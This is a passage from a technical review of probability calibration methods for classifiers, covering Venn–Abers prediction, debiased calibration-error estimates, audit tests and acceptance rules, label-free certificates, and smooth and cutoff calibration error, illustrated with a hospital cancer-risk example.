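A larger limitation is that the bound is relative to the best curve in the family. If the best sigmoid has a calibration error of 5%, the theorem allows an error of about 7.1% plus the tolerance, and more data won't necessarily help. Histogram binning doesn't have this limitation because its outputs approach the true frequencies in the bins, whatever the shape of the calibration curve. Gupta and Ramdas add that for some distributions, every one-to-one curve has such a large error that a bound relative to the best one guarantees nothing.

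A conference reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper suggested using the Platt-scaled model and measuring the binned version's error only as a check. This wouldn't certify the Platt-scaled model, because binning can hide its calibration error, so the hospital has to use the binned version it checked. Another reviewer objected that binning slightly increases the mean squared error and that most forecasters care more about overall accuracy than about a limit on calibration error. The objection is reasonable for a weather service, but less so for a hospital that has to show its probabilities are right.

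### Venn–Abers prediction

Venn–Abers prediction guarantees perfect calibration with any number of recalibration cases, but it outputs two probabilities instead of one. *Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) introduced it as a modification of isotonic regression. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version in which the network stays fixed. For each new patient, the hospital adds the patient to the recalibration data with the label 0, fits isotonic regression, and takes the patient's fitted probability as p₀. It then changes the label to 1 and refits to get p₁.

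Now let P be p₁ if the patient turns out to have cancer and p₀ if not. The theorem states that

E[Y | P] = P.

The guarantee holds because, with the correct label, the new patient and the n recalibration cases are n + 1 independent draws, and the new patient is equally likely to be any of them. Isotonic regression assigns each group of cases the observed frequency in that group. So if the new patient's output is 0.3, the patient is a random member of a group in which exactly 30% have cancer.

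One of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated, but which one depends on the outcome the hospital is trying to predict. A method that always output the pair 0 and 1 would also satisfy the theorem, since one of the two always matches the outcome. Van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, point out that replacing isotonic regression with bins of one case each has this result. The guarantee is informative only if p₀ and p₁ are close together.

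The pair is not a confidence interval, because the true probability can lie outside it. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) states that the interval is guaranteed to contain the true probability, but Vovk and Petej did not prove this, and a simple example shows that it's false. Gupta and colleagues consider a single bin that contains every case. If 20 of 100 recalibration patients have cancer, the pair is 20/101 and 21/101, or 19.8% and 20.8%. The interval is about 1 point wide, but the standard error of a rate estimated from 100 patients is about 4 points. If the true rate is 20%, the interval contains it only when exactly 20 of the 100 patients have cancer, which happens about 10% of the time.

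The guarantee also averages over all the recalibration datasets that the hospital might have drawn, but the hospital has only one. Van der Laan and Alaa call calibration averaged over datasets marginal, and calibration for a particular dataset conditional. They show that, for a fixed dataset, the squared calibration error of each fitted map shrinks roughly in proportion to k/n, where k is the number of distinct outputs and n is the size of the dataset, so Venn–Abers predictions become reliable with enough data.

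For decisions that require a single number, a common choice is p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), which is 21/102, or 20.6%, in the example. The guarantee of perfect calibration does not extend to this merged probability. Gupta and colleagues tried and failed to prove that the midpoint of p₀ and p₁ is calibrated to within half the distance between them, and the single-bin example suggests that any such bound needs an extra term of order 1/√n. Vovk and Petej recommend keeping both numbers, because the distance between them indicates how much the prediction depends on one additional case.

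### What binning costs in sharpness

Any method that outputs one number per bin gives all patients in a bin the same prediction, even if their risks differ. The resulting loss in sharpness equals the variance of the true frequency C within the bins, averaged over all cases. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, add this loss to the squared calibration error and ask how many bins minimize the total. More bins reduce the loss in sharpness but leave fewer cases per bin, which increases the calibration error.

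To see how the two balance, suppose C is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With B equal-count bins, the variance of C within a bin is 1/(12B²), and sampling noise adds about B/(6n) to the squared calibration error. The sum is smallest when B³ = n, so the best number of bins is 10 for 1,000 recalibration cases and 20 for 8,000. With 1,000 cases and 10 bins, the sum is about 0.0025. Even a forecaster who knew C exactly would have a Brier score of 0.167 here, so binning raises the score by about 1.5%.

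Sun and colleagues find that the same cube-root rule holds more generally, with a total loss of order n^(−2/3). They assume that the true frequency never decreases as the score rises, and that it doesn't change too much between patients whose scores are close in rank. Without the second assumption, they can bound the loss in sharpness only by 2/B. The calibration guarantee requires neither assumption, so the model is still calibrated if they fail, though it is less useful.

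Rare diseases are a harder case. Suppose 2% of patients have cancer and the hospital uses ten equal-count bins. Even if the network ranks every patient with cancer above every healthy patient, the top bin contains a tenth of all patients, and only 20% of them have cancer. Apart from sampling noise, no patient can receive a probability above 20%. The hospital could use narrower bins at the top, but these would contain fewer cases and have wider margins. Scaling-binning eases this trade-off because it tolerates more bins. On CIFAR-10, among models with a calibration error of at most 2%, its mean squared error was 9% lower than that of histogram binning.

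### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Isotonic regression determines its bins from the data, and until recently nobody had a useful distribution-free bound on its ECE. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, obtained one by counting how many different values isotonic regression can output. Each value is the fraction of events in a block of cases. A block of one case gives 0 or 1, a block of two adds only 1/2, and a block of three adds 1/3 and 2/3. More distinct values therefore require larger blocks, which limits n cases to at most about 0.88 n^(2/3) values, or about 410 for 10,000 cases.

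It follows that the ECE shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/6), up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the distribution. This settles the question of whether isotonic regression eventually becomes calibrated, but the rate is very slow. Halving the bound takes at least 64 times as much data. With the constants in the proof and the largest possible number of outputs, the bound falls below 100% only with tens of millions of cases. A hospital that needs a numerical certificate is better off with histogram binning. (Isotonic regression also has a bound on its cutoff calibration error, a different measure that a later section explains.)

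All of these guarantees assume that the recalibration labels are correct. Suppose a radiologist misses 20% of cancers and reports cancer in 5% of healthy patients. In a bin where 10% of patients have cancer, 12.5% will be labelled positive, so histogram binning will output 12.5%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves a high-probability bound for a version of histogram binning that corrects for such errors. This version averages the corrected labels in each bin and moves any average below 0 or above 1 to the nearest valid probability. The correction requires separate data to estimate how often the labellers are wrong.

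Another assumption is that the cases are independent draws. Online recalibration does not need this assumption. Cases arrive one at a time, and the method adjusts its outputs as it learns the results. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) shows that a method can reach a calibration error of ε in on the order of 1/ε³ rounds while adding at most ε² to the squared loss of the original predictions, and that no method can improve on this number of rounds by more than a constant factor. Sun and colleagues' rate for independent draws gives the same order. Calibration takes fewer rounds if the method does not have to preserve the quality of the original forecasts.

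Other recent papers use different error measures. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) gives the first guarantee for recalibration by kernel logistic regression, which fits a flexible smooth curve in place of Platt's sigmoid. The outputs remain continuous, and the bound is possible because it is on smooth calibration error instead of the ECE. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) keeps the equal-count bins but analyses how much a decision maker could still gain by adjusting the model's probabilities before acting on them.

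## Checking a finished model with audit data

Suppose a hospital has a finished model with B possible outputs, for instance from histogram binning, and n newly labelled cases that played no part in training or recalibration. It will use the model only if the calibration error is below some threshold, say 3%. Each output recurs many times in the audit data, so the hospital can compare it with the frequency of the event among the cases that received it. (For a continuous-output model, the result would apply only to a binned version, whose error can be much lower.)

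### Why the usual estimate is too high

Let N be the number of audit cases with output s, and q the fraction of them in which the event happened. The plug-in estimate of the squared calibration error uses these observed frequencies in place of the true ones:

Σ (N/n)(s − q)²,

where the sum runs over the B outputs. As noted earlier, sampling noise makes this kind of estimate too high on average. If the model is perfectly calibrated, (s − q)² averages s(1 − s)/N, the variance of a frequency based on N cases. After weighting by N/n, each output adds s(1 − s)/n.

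Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 100 outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, each used equally often, and is audited on 10,000 cases. The average of s(1 − s) is 1/6, so the plug-in estimate of the squared calibration error averages 100/(6 × 10,000), or about 0.0017. The square root of that is about 4%, so a hospital with a 3% threshold would reject the model even though it has no calibration error. The plug-in estimate of the ECE has the same problem and averages about 3.1% for this model.

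### The debiased estimate

Meteorologists had already worked out a correction for this bias, which Kumar and colleagues adopt. It subtracts an estimate of the chance variation from each squared gap:

Σ (N/n)[(s − q)² − q(1 − q)/(N − 1)].

In the example, the correction removes 0.0017 on average, so the debiased estimate averages zero. Individual estimates fall on both sides of zero, so a well-calibrated model can have a negative estimated squared error.

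The errors of individual cases, Y − s, also show why the debiased estimate works. The plug-in estimate uses products of the errors of two cases with the same output, but it also includes each case's squared error, which is never negative. The debiased estimate keeps only the products of two different cases. Because their outcomes are independent, each product averages (C − s)², where C is the true frequency. This is the squared gap that the hospital wants to know.

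The correction also changes how the required audit size grows with the number of outputs. These figures are for a perfectly calibrated model and 10,000 cases.

| Outputs | Average plug-in estimate | Its square root | Standard deviation of the debiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00017 | 1.3% | 0.00008 |
| 100 | 0.0017 | 4.1% | 0.00026 |
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 12.9% | 0.00086 |

Each of the B outputs adds a positive bias of order 1/n to the plug-in estimate, so the total bias is of order B/n. Debiasing leaves noise that is also of order 1/n per output, but this noise can be positive or negative, so much of it cancels and the total is only of order √B/n. To measure a squared error of 𝓔², the bias or noise must be small compared with 𝓔². This takes on the order of B/𝓔² cases for the plug-in estimate and √B/𝓔² for the debiased one.

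Kumar and colleagues prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, these numbers of cases are enough to estimate the true squared error to within 50% with high probability. They assume the model uses each output at least half as often as it would if all outputs were equally common. The theorem contains an unspecified constant, so a hospital can't use it to calculate how many patients to recruit.

They left open whether another estimator could do better. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves that the square root is unavoidable in a related problem, estimating the error of swap multicalibration, which is a stronger property than calibration. For a fixed collection of groups and a model with m outputs, estimating this error to within ε takes at least on the order of √m/ε² cases. The proof doesn't cover plain calibration.

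To compare the two estimates on a real network, Kumar and colleagues used 3,000 CIFAR-10 images to recalibrate and bin a VGG16 classifier and kept another 7,000 for the audit. They treated the 7,000 images as the whole population, so they knew the true error. Then they drew 1,000 samples from it and computed both estimates on each. The debiased estimate was much closer to the true error, especially with small samples and with 100 bins per class instead of 10. They also propose a correction for the ECE, but have no proof that it works as well.

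### Testing for miscalibration

Even an unbiased estimate can be far off in a single audit. A hypothesis test accounts for this. The auditor assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated, then calculates how often such a model would show an error at least as large as the observed one. If this would happen less than 5% of the time, the auditor rejects the assumption.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, published in 1980 for logistic regression, compares observed with expected counts in groups of cases with similar scores. It sums (observed − expected)²/expected over the events and non-events in every group. In the three-bin table at the beginning, the top bin has 100 patients with a mean score of 0.90, so we expect 90 with cancer and 10 without. The actual counts are 70 and 30, which gives 400/90 + 400/10, or about 44. The other two bins bring the total to 73. A calibrated model would average about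 3 and exceed 11.3 only 1% of the time. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, point out that dividing by the group size instead of the expected count gives the plug-in estimate, apart from a constant factor.

For most other statistics, the auditor can find the cut-off by simulation. The auditor keeps the scores fixed, then thousands of times draws a new outcome for each case using the model's own probability and recomputes the statistic. This gives the range of values the statistic would take if the model were calibrated, including any bias in the estimate. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) builds on a version of this method because the method works with any estimator of calibration error.

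Kernel tests, which Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah proposed in 2019, avoid bins. They use the average of

(Y − f(X)) (Y′ − f(X′)) k(f(X), f(X′))

over pairs of different cases. The kernel k is close to 1 when the two scores are similar and close to 0 when they are far apart. Binning roughly corresponds to a kernel that is 1 for two scores in the same bin and 0 otherwise. With a suitable kernel, the population average is zero only if the model is calibrated. But its size depends on the kernel, so a value of 0.001, say, has no direct translation into percentage points of error.

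T-Cal, the test by Lee and colleagues, applies a debiased estimate to continuous scores. It repeats the calculation with 2, 4, 8 and more bins and rejects calibration if any result is too large. The cut-off for each result is stricter to allow for the repetition. Few bins are best for detecting broad errors, but many are needed to detect errors that change direction over a short range of scores.

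The smoothness assumption enters only on one side. T-Cal keeps its false alarm rate whatever the calibration curve looks like, so a rejection doesn't depend on smoothness. Its ability to detect miscalibration does. If the curve has Hölder smoothness s (which is 1 for a Lipschitz curve) and there are K classes, the smallest error that it can reliably detect is of order

n^(−2s/(4s + K − 1)),

apart from a logarithmic factor, and no test can have a better rate. For a Lipschitz curve and two classes, this is the n^(−2/5) given earlier. For calibration of the whole probability vector with ten classes, halving the detectable error takes about 90 times as many cases, compared with 5.7 times for two classes.

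Lee and colleagues also show that the plug-in estimate can be a bad test statistic. They construct an underconfident model whose plug-in estimate is lower on average than that of a perfectly calibrated model. The true frequencies of the underconfident model are closer to 0 and 1, where outcomes vary less. With many bins, this reduces the estimate's bias by more than the squared calibration error adds.

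### Why passing a test does not verify calibration

A test can miss miscalibration because the audit is too small. Suppose a model gives every patient a 10% probability of cancer when the true rate is 15%. In an audit of 100 patients, a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects calibration if fewer than 5 or more than 16 have cancer. At a true rate of 15%, the test rejects calibration only about a third of the time.

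*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that a test for perfect calibration will reject any real model if the sample is large enough, since none is perfectly calibrated. Lee and colleagues' experiments show some of this effect. One network with a binned ECE of 1.40% passed with 8,000 CIFAR-100 images, while another with 0.46% failed with 40,000 ImageNet images. Passing the test is therefore not enough reason to choose the first network over the second.

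*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026), which is about models that predict quantities, starts from the assumption that a model is miscalibrated by no more than a specified amount, rather than perfectly calibrated. This tolerance keeps a large audit from rejecting a model for a trivial error, but a bad model can still pass a small audit.

Lee and colleagues state that failing to reject calibration doesn't mean accepting it, but that one may use the model as if it were calibrated until contrary evidence appears. This seems fine for sorting photographs, but in a hospital it puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because the less data the hospital collects, the more likely a bad model is to pass. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) describes a test that starts by assuming the model is miscalibrated, an assumption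 rejected only on evidence that the model is close to calibrated.

### An acceptance rule

With an upper confidence bound, the hospital also needs evidence that the model's error is small, instead of assuming so until the data show otherwise. The hospital computes a 95% bound from the audit data and accepts the model only if the bound is below the threshold. A model whose error exceeds the threshold can pass only if the bound falls below its true error, which happens at most 5% of the time. Collecting too little data makes the bound larger and rejection more likely.

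The plug-in ECE gives a simple bound of this kind. Its upward bias does no harm here, since it means that the plug-in ECE is, on average, at least as large as the true ECE. Replacing one audit case changes it by at most 2/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far such a quantity can stray from its average, we have with probability at least 95%

ECE ≤ plug-in ECE + √(2 ln 20 / n).

The last term is 2.4 percentage points for 10,000 cases and 1.2 points for 40,000. Unlike the plug-in ECE, it does not depend on the number of outputs. For the perfectly calibrated model with 100 outputs, the bound averages 5.6% with 10,000 cases, so the model fails at a 3% threshold. With 40,000 cases, the bound averages 2.8% and the model usually passes. If the model had only ten outputs, about 15,000 cases would be enough.

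The audit cases have to be independent draws from the population in which the hospital will use the model. The hospital also has to choose the model and the threshold before it looks at the results. If it audits 20 candidate models on the same data and keeps whichever pass, the chance of accepting at least one bad model can be far above 5%. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the hospital can replace ln 20 with ln 400, which raises the margin for 10,000 cases from 2.4 points to 3.5.

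Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues derive a confidence interval for the squared calibration error from the debiased estimate, and its upper end can be used in the same rule. If the number of bins were fixed, the estimate's random error would shrink in proportion to 1/n for a calibrated model but only to 1/√n for a miscalibrated one. The auditor doesn't know which kind the model is, so the interval allows for both cases. It is valid for continuous scores, but only in the limit of large samples, and it requires a Hölder-continuous curve and a number of bins that grows at a suitable rate. Sun and colleagues also found that the bootstrap, a common method that resamples the audit data, gives intervals that miss the true value too often, especially when the calibration error is small.

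They suggest that a vendor whose interval includes zero can argue that the model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one. This argument has the same weakness as passing a test, since an interval from 0 to 10% also includes zero. The hospital should therefore look at the upper end of the interval.

The absolute value in the ECE causes a further problem because it has a kink at zero, where a well-calibrated model's gaps are. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces quantities that have such kinks with smooth approximations that become sharper as the sample grows. The resulting confidence intervals remain valid in large samples even if many gaps are exactly zero, as long as not too many are tiny but nonzero.

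### New estimators for continuous scores

Two estimators from 2026 don't use bins. The first, from *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026), measures how much recalibration could improve the model's predictions. For the ECE, the auditor needs only the direction of the error at each score. The auditor fits a recalibration map on four fifths of the audit data and uses it to guess, for each case in the remaining fifth, whether the true frequency is above or below the model's score. The case contributes Y − f(X) if the guess is "above" and f(X) − Y if it is "below". The auditor repeats this for each fifth and averages the results.

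Suppose the score is 0.70 and the true frequency is 0.60. If the guess is correctly that the score is too high, such cases contribute 0.10 on average, which is the gap. If the guess is wrong, they contribute −0.10. The average over many audits therefore cannot exceed the true ECE, and equals it if all the guesses are right. The map can be quite wrong about the size of an error without affecting the estimate, as long as it gets the direction right, but estimating the squared error requires an accurate map.

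Berta and colleagues compared V-ECE with 16 other estimators on 176 yes-or-no classifiers for tabular data. They fitted a separate model to the relation between scores and outcomes and drew new outcomes from it, so that the true error was known. V-ECE was the most accurate for the squared error, statistically tied with one of its own variants and ahead of the debiased estimate. For the ECE, a variant with a simpler recalibration map was slightly more accurate than the default version, which was about as accurate as an ordinary plug-in estimate with equal-count bins. The default version recovered a median of 84% of the true ECE but only 37% of the squared error. With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators on every measure.

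Most of these yes-or-no classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true ECE of 1.2%, and the simulated outcomes may lack the irregularities of real ones. Apart from these limitations, V-ECE is a poor basis for accepting a model because it can be low even for a miscalibrated model if the recalibration map is inaccurate. A high value, after allowing for sampling noise, is good evidence of miscalibration.

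The second estimator again multiplies the errors of two different cases. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort the cases by score and multiply the errors of neighbours, whose scores are almost equal. Their estimate, rankECE, is the sum of these products divided by n. Its average is never above the true squared error and is at most (V + 1)/n below it, where V is the total amount by which the gap between true frequency and score rises and falls as the score goes from 0 to 1. If a higher score never means a lower risk, V is at most 2, so with 10,000 cases the average is at most 0.0003 too low.

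In experiments on simulated data and on Amazon and Yelp reviews, rankECE was closer to the true squared error than the binned estimates were. Its margin for sampling noise does not assume smoothness, but at 95% confidence and 10,000 cases that margin is 0.031 on the squared scale. Even if the estimate were zero, the hospital could conclude only that the root-mean-square error is below about 18%. Typical noise is much smaller than this worst-case margin, but a certificate has to use a bound that the auditor can prove.

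No estimator of the ECE is reliable for continuous scores without assumptions about the calibration curve. Another option is to estimate a different measure of calibration error. Rossellini and colleagues show that the cutoff calibration error can be estimated with a margin of order 1/√n for every distribution.

### Checks without labels

Labels are often expensive or arrive late, so it would be useful to audit a model without them. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) shows that this is sometimes possible for models that answer several related questions about the same input, such as "Is this tumour malignant?" and "Is this tumour not malignant?" If the answers to both questions are calibrated, their averages equal the true frequencies of the two events, which must add up to 100%. Suppose the model answers 80% to both questions on every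 input. Whatever the true frequencies are, the two calibration errors add up to at least 60 percentage points, so we know without any labels that their average is at least 30 points.

Kato calls such a bound a certificate, but unlike the certificates discussed so far, it bounds the error from below. The general method treats the model's answers as prices for bets. Suppose a bettor can choose stakes that make money on average even when every bet is settled in the logically possible way that is worst for the bettor. Then the answers cannot all be calibrated, and the average profit in that worst case is a lower bound on the calibration error. For a bound on ordinary calibration error, the stake on each question may depend only on the model's answer to that question.

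In a preregistered study, Kato tested four models on two collections of texts, with questions about each text's topic. One of the eight combinations didn't meet the criterion for going beyond the pilot. The other seven had positive certificates, from 0.029 for a commercial model called Jev to 0.194 for the language model Qwen3.5-4B. It took between 170 and 1,580 texts to find the first evidence of miscalibration. Estimates that used the labels were higher in every case, and the certificates were about half to nine tenths as large.

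A certificate applies to the average error over all the questions, not to any particular one. In the tumour example, the answers to one question might be perfectly calibrated and those to the other badly miscalibrated. Counting contradictions is also misleading. Suppose half of all tumours are malignant, and a model always answers the first question correctly with 0% or 100%, but always answers the second with 50%. The two answers never add up to 100%, but both are perfectly calibrated.

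A check without labels cannot show that a model is calibrated. If a model's answers are logically consistent, the outcome for each input could be drawn at random with exactly the probabilities the model states, and the model would then be perfectly calibrated. The outcomes could also have nothing to do with those same answers, and an auditor without labels cannot distinguish the two cases. A certificate of zero therefore means only that the answers do not rule out calibration. The certificate is always zero for a model that outputs a single probability of cancer for each patient, because there is no other answer for that probability to contradict.

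## Error measures that can be tested and acted on

No audit can put a useful upper bound on the ECE of a continuous-output model without assumptions about its calibration curve. A hospital that wants to keep continuous scores could try to bound a different measure of calibration error. Rossellini and colleagues ask for a measure that is testable, meaning that a finite sample is enough to estimate it reliably, and actionable, meaning that a small value limits the loss incurred by people who act on the predictions.

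### A small change in the scores

Rossellini and colleagues use an example with two kinds of case, retold here with patients. In it, 75% of patients have an infection, and a model gives every patient a 75% probability of infection. The model is calibrated, so its ECE is 0. If the scores then shift by one percentage point, to 74% for infected patients and 76% for healthy ones, everyone with a score of 74% is infected and nobody with a score of 76% is. The ECE becomes 0.75 × 0.26 + 0.25 × 0.76 = 0.385. Shifting the scores by ε instead gives an ECE of 3/8 + ε, so even a tiny change raises the ECE from 0 to about 3/8.

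A doctor treats every patient whose probability is at least 75%. This is the right threshold if treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of 0.75 and failing to treat an infected one incurs a loss of 0.25. With the changed scores, the doctor treats all the healthy patients and none of the infected ones, for an average loss of 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 3/8. With the constant forecast, the doctor treats everybody, for an average loss of 3/16. But a doctor who knew what the changed scores meant could make perfect decisions by treating only the patients with 74%.

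The ECE is actionable because it reflects this problem. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, for any threshold, no other rule based on the same scores can lower the average loss by more than the ECE. In the example, the best rule lowers the average loss by 3/8 and the ECE is 3/8 + ε, so the bound is almost exact.

In *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022), Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues consider the same kind of jump a defect. In their example, two inputs are equally common, and the event never happens for one and always happens for the other. If the model scores them just below and just above 50%, its ECE is almost 1/2, but if it scores both at exactly 50%, its ECE is 0. With equal-width bins, the binned error for the two slightly different scores is about 1/2 if the number of bins is even, because a boundary at 50% separates the scores, and 0 if the number is odd. A neural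 network probably gives every person a slightly different score, so Błasiok and colleagues expect the ECE to greatly overstate how far the network is from being calibrated.

### Distance from calibration

They propose to measure that distance directly. The distance from calibration is the smallest average change in the scores that would make the model perfectly calibrated:

dCE(f) = min E|f(X) − g(X)|,

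where the minimum is over all perfectly calibrated models g. (Strictly, it is an infimum.) For the infected patients above, the constant forecast of 75% is calibrated and only ε away, so the distance is at most ε. The distance never exceeds the ECE, because replacing each score by the true frequency at that score gives a calibrated model.

An auditor who sees only scores and outcomes can't determine this distance exactly, because the same scores and outcomes can occur at different distances. Suppose half the patients get a score of 45% and half get 55%, and in both groups 50% are ill. If the scans contain no further information about who is ill, the only calibrated model gives everybody 50%, and the distance is 5 percentage points. But suppose the scans do distinguish ill patients from healthy ones, and the model doesn't use this information. Then we could raise the score of some ill patients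 from 45% to 55%, and lower the score of equally many healthy patients from 55% to 45%. Doing this for 5% of the patients in each group makes the model calibrated, and the average change is 5% of 10 points, or half a percentage point.

Błasiok and colleagues therefore define a lower distance, the smallest value compatible with the scores and outcomes, and an upper distance, the largest. They prove that

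lower distance ≤ dCE ≤ upper distance ≤ 4 × √(lower distance).

A square root is necessary because, if the scores are 50% ± α, one distance is α and the other is 2α².

A hospital can get an upper bound on its model's distance from calibration by adding the width of the widest bin to the binned error. Replacing each patient's score with the true frequency in their bin produces a calibrated model. This changes each score by at most the bin's width plus the gap between the bin's mean score and its true frequency, and the average of these gaps across patients is the binned error. With 20 equal bins, each 5% wide, and a binned error of 2%, the distance is at most 7%, apart from sampling noise.

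### Smooth calibration error

The lower distance is closely related to the smooth calibration error, which Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced in 2008 under another name:

smCE(f) = max E[w(f(X)) (Y − f(X))].

The maximum is over all functions w of the score that take values between −1 and 1 and change by no more than the score does. We can think of w as the stake in a bet that pays Y − f(X) per unit. If any stake between −1 and 1 were allowed, a bettor would do best to stake 1 where the scores are too low and −1 where they are too high, and the average profit would be the ECE. The smooth calibration error is the largest average profit when the stake can change by no more than the score does.

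For the infected patients, the stakes at 74% and 76% can differ by at most 0.02, so the profit on one group almost cancels the loss on the other. The smooth calibration error is about 0.009, compared with an ECE of 0.385.

The same restriction makes the measure testable. In a sample of continuous scores, almost every case has its own score, so a bettor choosing stakes freely could fit each stake to that case's outcome and make a large profit even against a calibrated model. When stakes can change only slowly with the score, cases with similar scores get almost the same stake, and their random errors cancel. The smooth calibration error of a sample of n cases is therefore within order 1/√n of the true value, whatever the distribution. Błasiok and colleagues also show that it can be computed efficiently with a linear program.

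They prove that the smooth calibration error is between half the lower distance and twice the lower distance. Together with the inequalities above, this bounds the distance from calibration, but only loosely. In the example with scores of 45% and 55%, the smooth calibration error is 0.0025, so these bounds put the distance between about 0.1 and 28 percentage points. Rossellini and colleagues call the distance from calibration testable, which is true of the lower distance but too strong for the distance itself. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, add that the upper distance isn't easy to estimate either. Getting better than a quadratic approximation takes more data when the model has more distinct scores.

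With the Laplace kernel, k(s, t) = exp(−|s − t|), the kernel calibration error described earlier is small exactly when the lower distance is small. The more common Gaussian kernel doesn't have this property, because the error can be far smaller than any fixed power of the distance.

### Why smooth calibration does not protect a threshold

The doctor's rule changes abruptly at 75%, so two patients with almost equal scores can get opposite decisions. Neither the distance from calibration nor the smooth calibration error limits the loss from such a rule. A loss is proper if a forecaster minimizes it on average by stating the true probability, as with the Brier score. For any ε, Gopalan and colleagues construct a proper loss between −1 and 1 and scores with a smooth calibration error of at most ε. These scores have an average loss of 1, which a suitable adjustment of the scores reduces to 0.

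Adding random noise to the scores before acting on them restores some protection. Suppose the doctor adds a random amount between −10 and 10 percentage points to each patient's score. A healthy patient with a score of 76% then has a 55% chance of being treated, and an infected patient with a score of 74% has a 45% chance. The average loss falls from 0.375 to about 0.206, close to the 0.1875 of the constant forecast.

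A 2025 result, which Gopalan and colleagues generalize, shows that this works for every bounded proper loss. With noise of size σ, the average loss exceeds that of any calibrated forecast at distance W by at most a constant times (σ + W/σ). If σ is near the square root of the smooth calibration error, the bound for the nearest calibrated forecast is of the same order as σ. But that forecast may be as uninformative as "75% for everybody". The noise doesn't recover the perfect decisions that the original scores allowed, and a doctor may reasonably object to randomizing treatment.

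### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues look for a measure that is testable and also protects people with thresholds. Their cutoff calibration error is

max |E[(Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) in I}]|,

where the maximum is over all intervals I of scores, and the last factor is 1 if the score lies in I and 0 otherwise. In words, the auditor looks for the range of scores over which the total error, as a share of all cases, is largest. Mingda Qiao and Eric Zhao independently proposed an equivalent measure while studying forecasts made in sequence.

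Intervals are enough for many decisions. Suppose a doctor who treats patients with scores of 75% or higher wonders whether 60% would have been a better threshold. The change affects only patients with scores between 60% and 75%, and treating one of them lowers the loss by Y − 0.75. Since their scores are all below 0.75, Y − 0.75 is less than Y − f(X), so the average reduction in loss is at most the cutoff calibration error. The same argument works for a higher threshold. A rule that treated only patients below some score would change decisions in two intervals, so it could lower the loss by up to twice the cutoff calibration error, which is the general bound that Rossellini and colleagues prove for monotone rules.

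For the infected patients, the cutoff error is about 3/16. Lowering the threshold to 74% means treating everybody, which saves 3/16. Reversing the order saves 3/8, so both bounds are nearly exact. The cutoff error also isn't continuous, since here it jumps from 0 to 3/16 when the scores change by ε.

The cutoff error can be small even when the scores for a small group of patients are very wrong. If the error is 1%, the average gap between scores and outcomes in an interval can be as large as 1% divided by the interval's share of patients. For the 2% of patients with the highest scores, the gap could be 50 percentage points. That is acceptable if the concern is the average loss over all patients, but not if it is only the high-risk group.

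The estimate from n audit cases is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √n

of the true cutoff error. At 95% confidence this is 22.4/√n, or 22 percentage points for 10,000 cases. About 560,000 cases would reduce it to 3 points. The actual error is usually much smaller. In simulations with 1,000 cases by Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, estimates of the cutoff error had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, while the formula gives a margin of 71. The constant of 20 comes from a general-purpose proof, so a sharper one may be possible.

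### Recalibration and the cutoff error

Isotonic regression controls the cutoff error with a finite amount of data and no assumptions about the calibration curve. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cutoff error of the recalibrated model is at most

(30 + 2√(2 ln(2/δ))) / √n.

The method outputs the observed frequency in each block of recalibration cases, so the errors within a block add up to zero. Any interval of outputs contains only whole blocks, so the cutoff error on the recalibration data is also zero. The bound therefore only needs to cover the difference between those data and the population. Halving this bound takes four times as much data, compared with at least 64 times for the bound on the ECE of isotonic regression. The constants are again large, and at 95% confidence a bound of 5% requires about 500,000 recalibration cases.

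Platt scaling has no such guarantee. In the earlier example with four outputs, the fitted curve's distance from calibration, and therefore its cutoff error, stays above zero even with infinite data. This happens because Platt scaling chooses only two numbers. The best fit makes the average error and the average of the error times the score both zero, but errors over particular intervals can remain. Rossellini and colleagues describe a modified version of Platt scaling that has the same guarantee as isotonic regression.

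### Swap regret and calibration decision loss

The bound for monotone rules ignores some possible improvements. Rossellini and colleagues defend this by noting that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Bairaktari and colleagues consider the restriction arbitrary and argue that it misses systematic overconfidence. Their claim about overconfidence is too strong, because temperature scaling corrects overconfidence with an increasing map. But the restriction does miss errors that no monotone map can correct, for example if patients with middling scores are at higher risk than patients with low or high scores.

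A stricter standard uses swap regret, a concept from game theory. A user chooses among several actions and receives a utility between 0 and 1 that depends on the action and the outcome. Swap regret is the most the user could have gained on average by consistently replacing each action with another, such as taking an umbrella whenever they had decided to leave it at home.

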